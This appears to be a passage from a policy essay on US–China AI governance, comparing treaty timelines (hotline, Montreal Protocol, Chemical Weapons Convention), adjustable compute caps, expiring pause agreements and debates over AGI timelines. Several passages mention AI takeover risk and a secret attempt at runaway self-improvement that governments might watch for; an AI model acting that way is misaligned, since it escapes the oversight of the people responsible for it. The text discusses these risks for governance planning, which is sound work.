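Li Yan (李艷), who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, still uses the phrase "red lines" in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, but for limits that a multilateral framework would place on how fiercely countries compete. Li also observes that nobody can yet say whether large language models lead to AGI, and treats this uncertainty as a reason for the United States and China to talk. On this view, the two countries don't need to agree on a timeline first.

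Neither researcher speaks for the Chinese government, but Xi has used compatible language. At the 2026 World AI Forum he called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). American experts also sort incidents into grades. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A scale for reporting incidents would be a modest start, because neither country would have to slow its AI development to adopt it.

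### How long agreements take

Forecasts of AGI are most useful to negotiators beside an estimate of how long the negotiations will take. History gives a wide range:

| Agreement | Start | In operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
| Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Formal negotiations, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
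| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreement to hold AI talks, November 2023 | Agreed in September 2026 | At least 2 years 10 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiations, 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

The dates for the hotline and the AI talks come from CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Much of the delay on AI was political. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, but agreeing on the channel took another four months. When the channel began to work is less clear. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that he understood it was already running, while the experts VOA consulted thought the governments still had groundwork to do.

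A pause would probably take longer than the hotline, which needed two terminals and a cable but no inspections. The slowest entry in the table, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is also the closest match to a pause, because its inspectors visit private factories that have trade secrets to protect.

If negotiations on a pause began in December 2026 and went as fast as those on the Montreal Protocol, the agreement would take effect in January 2029. Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts assumed development at full speed. On Halstead's dates, the agreement would have an even chance of taking effect before an automated coder exists. Its chance would be better on Lifland's dates and much worse on Kokotajlo's. All three now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which is more advanced than an automated coder, in 2027. On that forecast, only an agreement reached as quickly as the one on the hotline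 would be in time. This is presumably why they want companies to pause before governments reach an agreement.

Companies would also need time to arrange a pause. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break American antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Congress is considering a law that would give companies clearer protection when they work together on safety. Such a law would be worth having on any timeline, because it would take months off the time needed to arrange a pause without committing anyone to one.

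### Agreements that can change

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol quickly, partly because they didn't try to settle everything at once. In 1985 they had signed a framework convention that contained no binding cuts. The 1987 protocol then required richer countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. As the scientific findings became more worrying, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

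They could do this because the protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals already on the list, and parties can pass one by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. It binds all parties about six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels review the science at least every four years.

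AI agreements would need faster reviews. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that a developer may use for one model, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can do every year. After six months, a developer can do 1.7 times as much under the same cap. After fifteen months, about as long as the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force after it was signed, the developer can do almost four times as much, so a cap that changes only by ratification would always be out of date.

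Voting wouldn't work between two countries, because each would have a veto. Washington and Beijing could instead agree on a formula in advance, such as lowering the cap in line with measured gains in efficiency. They would then argue about the measurement, but that is a narrower dispute than renegotiating the treaty. Ozone was also an easier case than AI because industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them.

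States can also cope with uncertainty by setting an agreement to expire. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that states use limited terms as insurance against later events that might make a good agreement bad. Her model predicts that they will do so more when uncertainty is high and they are averse to risk, and less when renegotiation is difficult. A random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security supported these predictions.

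By this reasoning, an AI pause should have a short term. A government that would never give up its freedom to build AGI for thirty years might do so for one. But a fixed end brings back the last-round problem from the formal models. If both sides know when a pause expires, each has a reason to prepare for rapid development afterward, and perhaps to start early. Automatic renewal unless a party gives long notice would reduce this danger while still allowing parties to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined a long term, 25 years from 1970, with a review conference every five years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

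### Plans for one date and plans for any

People who accept the same forecast can disagree about which dates to plan for. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates the probability of each scenario from its leverage, the amount of good a person could do if that scenario came true.

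Preventing an AI takeover is worth more the better the future would be without one. In rough calculations, two of the researchers estimated that this future would be 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because the sudden takeoff in the 2027 scenario would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They put the value lower in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. By these estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

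The value of what a person could achieve in each scenario is multiplied by that scenario's probability. If the 2035 scenario were two and a half times as likely as the 2027 one, the same person would have to achieve 3.2 to 3.9 points in 2027 to justify concentrating on it. If new evidence made 2027 twice as likely as 2035, about 0.7 points would be enough. Large forecast revisions can change how a person should divide their effort, even though their leverage in each scenario stays the same.

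Forethought concludes that researchers and policy specialists who can work on takeover risk immediately should favour the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, while funders should favour the longer end, since money takes time to spend well. Work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, may do most good if automation is more than ten years away. Forethought calls its note rough and says it might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. The result also depends heavily on its view of Chinese influence, which readers in Beijing would be unlikely to share.

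Some work suits only short timelines or only long ones. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if time is short, while supporting junior politicians or building up AI safety research in China takes a long time to produce results. But Forethought warns that people can't always postpone the slow work until they know they have time for it. The governments in the verification example face the same problem.

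Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, thinks most revisions shouldn't affect anyone's plans. She argues that the risk has been clearly too high for years, and that an indefinite pause would be right whether AGI is two years away or ten. She thinks a project that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with. She has watched people abandon work that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which was usually worse.

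A simple calculation supports her last point. Say a project does 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, as long as AGI hasn't arrived, and the chances that it hasn't arrived by the end of each year are 70%, 50% and 35%. The project's expected value is 0.7 + 1 + 1.4, or 3.1 units, and almost half of that comes in 2029, after the median arrival date. A rushed replacement that does 1.5 units in 2027 and nothing later is worth about 1. If the three chances fall to 50%, 25% and 15%, the original project is still worth more, at 1.6 units compared with 0.75.

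Elmore's argument is weaker for choices close to a threshold, such as whether to build a crude verification system or a full one. One reply to her was that most officials don't yet believe powerful AI is near, and that careful evidence about dates has helped to persuade some of them. Elmore answers that dates cause panic and invite quibbling. She accepts that a good forecast can be worth making for planning and outreach, and objects mostly to the attention that each small change receives.

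The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* tries to change when advanced AI arrives rather than adapt to the forecast date. It proposes a delay starting from 2030, more than three years after the plan's publication in July 2026. Four months later, its authors had moved their forecast to 2027 and added an industry-wide pause before the plan begins. They also argued that China could probably steal the training recipe for the system they were forecasting, and maybe the model itself, which makes winning the race look less valuable. Their experience suggests that a plan needs a first step that people can take quickly. Mowshowitz expects slightly later dates but also wants more time, because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

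Other measures appeal to people who expect less dramatic change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, they and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay on where they agreed. Both groups favoured transparency, audits and incident reporting. They wanted governments to build enough expertise to follow what happens inside AI companies, and to watch for any secret attempt at runaway self-improvement. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems or make important decisions on its own.

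The last of these already matters with present systems. CCTV, citing CNN, reported in 2026 that an American military AI tool had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped write it.

The joint essay does not call for a pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere against policies that try to restrict who may build powerful AI. But a government that followed the essay's advice would acquire trained inspectors, access to the companies and a record of incidents, all of which it would need to verify a pause. It could therefore begin the slowest part of preparing to verify one before deciding whose timeline to believe.
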